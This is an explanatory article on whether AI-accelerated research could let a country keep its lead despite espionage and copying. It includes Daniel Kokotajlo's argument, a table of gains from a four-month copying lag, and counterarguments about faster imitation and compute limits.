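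The AI Futures Project prefers open research partly because outsiders need information to judge whether AI is safe. Another participant in the discussion raised a problem with letting only the American and Chinese governments see dangerous discoveries. If one discovery made superintelligence possible with few chips, both governments would have the method and each could run it secretly. Restricting research can delay such a discovery, but once someone has made it, limits on compute may no longer be enough to preserve the agreement.

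### Secrets when research speeds up

So far, a four-month lead has been too short to offset a large compute gap. Daniel Kokotajlo, who leads the AI Futures Project, argues that this could change if AI makes research much faster. Leaks, spying and the study of rivals' products happen at human speed, he says. If one country's research becomes 100 times as fast while its rivals still need months to copy each product, each product will be obsolete by the time they copy it.

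With a fixed copying lag of four months, the value of always being first grows as follows:

| Improvement in methods per year | Exclusive gain from a four-month lag |
|---|---|
| 3 times | 1.4 times |
| 10 times | 2.2 times |
| 100 times | 4.6 times |
| 1,000 times | 10 times |

Once AI does the research, a country could offset a tenfold compute gap without a single big breakthrough, if it made all the discoveries and its methods improved a thousandfold each year. It might also find the discoveries easier to protect, since Kokotajlo expects spies to have fewer people to recruit.

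The opposing view is that AI will speed up copying too. A country that studies a rival's product starts with clues the inventor didn't have, so there is no obvious reason for AI to speed up invention more than imitation. If yearly progress rose from threefold to thousandfold, research would be moving about six times as fast. If copying also became six times as fast, the lag would shrink from four months to 19 days, and the inventor's exclusive gain would stay at 1.4 times.

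Companies may also want to sell their best technology abroad, where it can earn a lot of money but rivals can study it. A leader may also need help from foreign firms with skills it lacks, such as ASML, the Dutch company that makes the most advanced chipmaking machines. Those firms could demand a share of the benefits.

Kokotajlo accepts that copying could become almost as fast as invention if both sides had equally good AI. But his argument is about a country that is months ahead, whose rivals have to study its inventions with weaker AI or none. Some parts of copying also can't speed up much, because a rival still has to train its own model, and its number of chips limits how fast it can do that. This would slow a rival with few chips much more than one with many.

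The side with more compute is also more likely to get this acceleration first. Kokotajlo thinks even a small country could pull away from the rest of the world with a large enough head start. He started to give the example of Israel being six months ahead with 5% of the world's compute while America had more than ten times as much, but withdrew it because he thought America's extra compute would let it catch up quickly.
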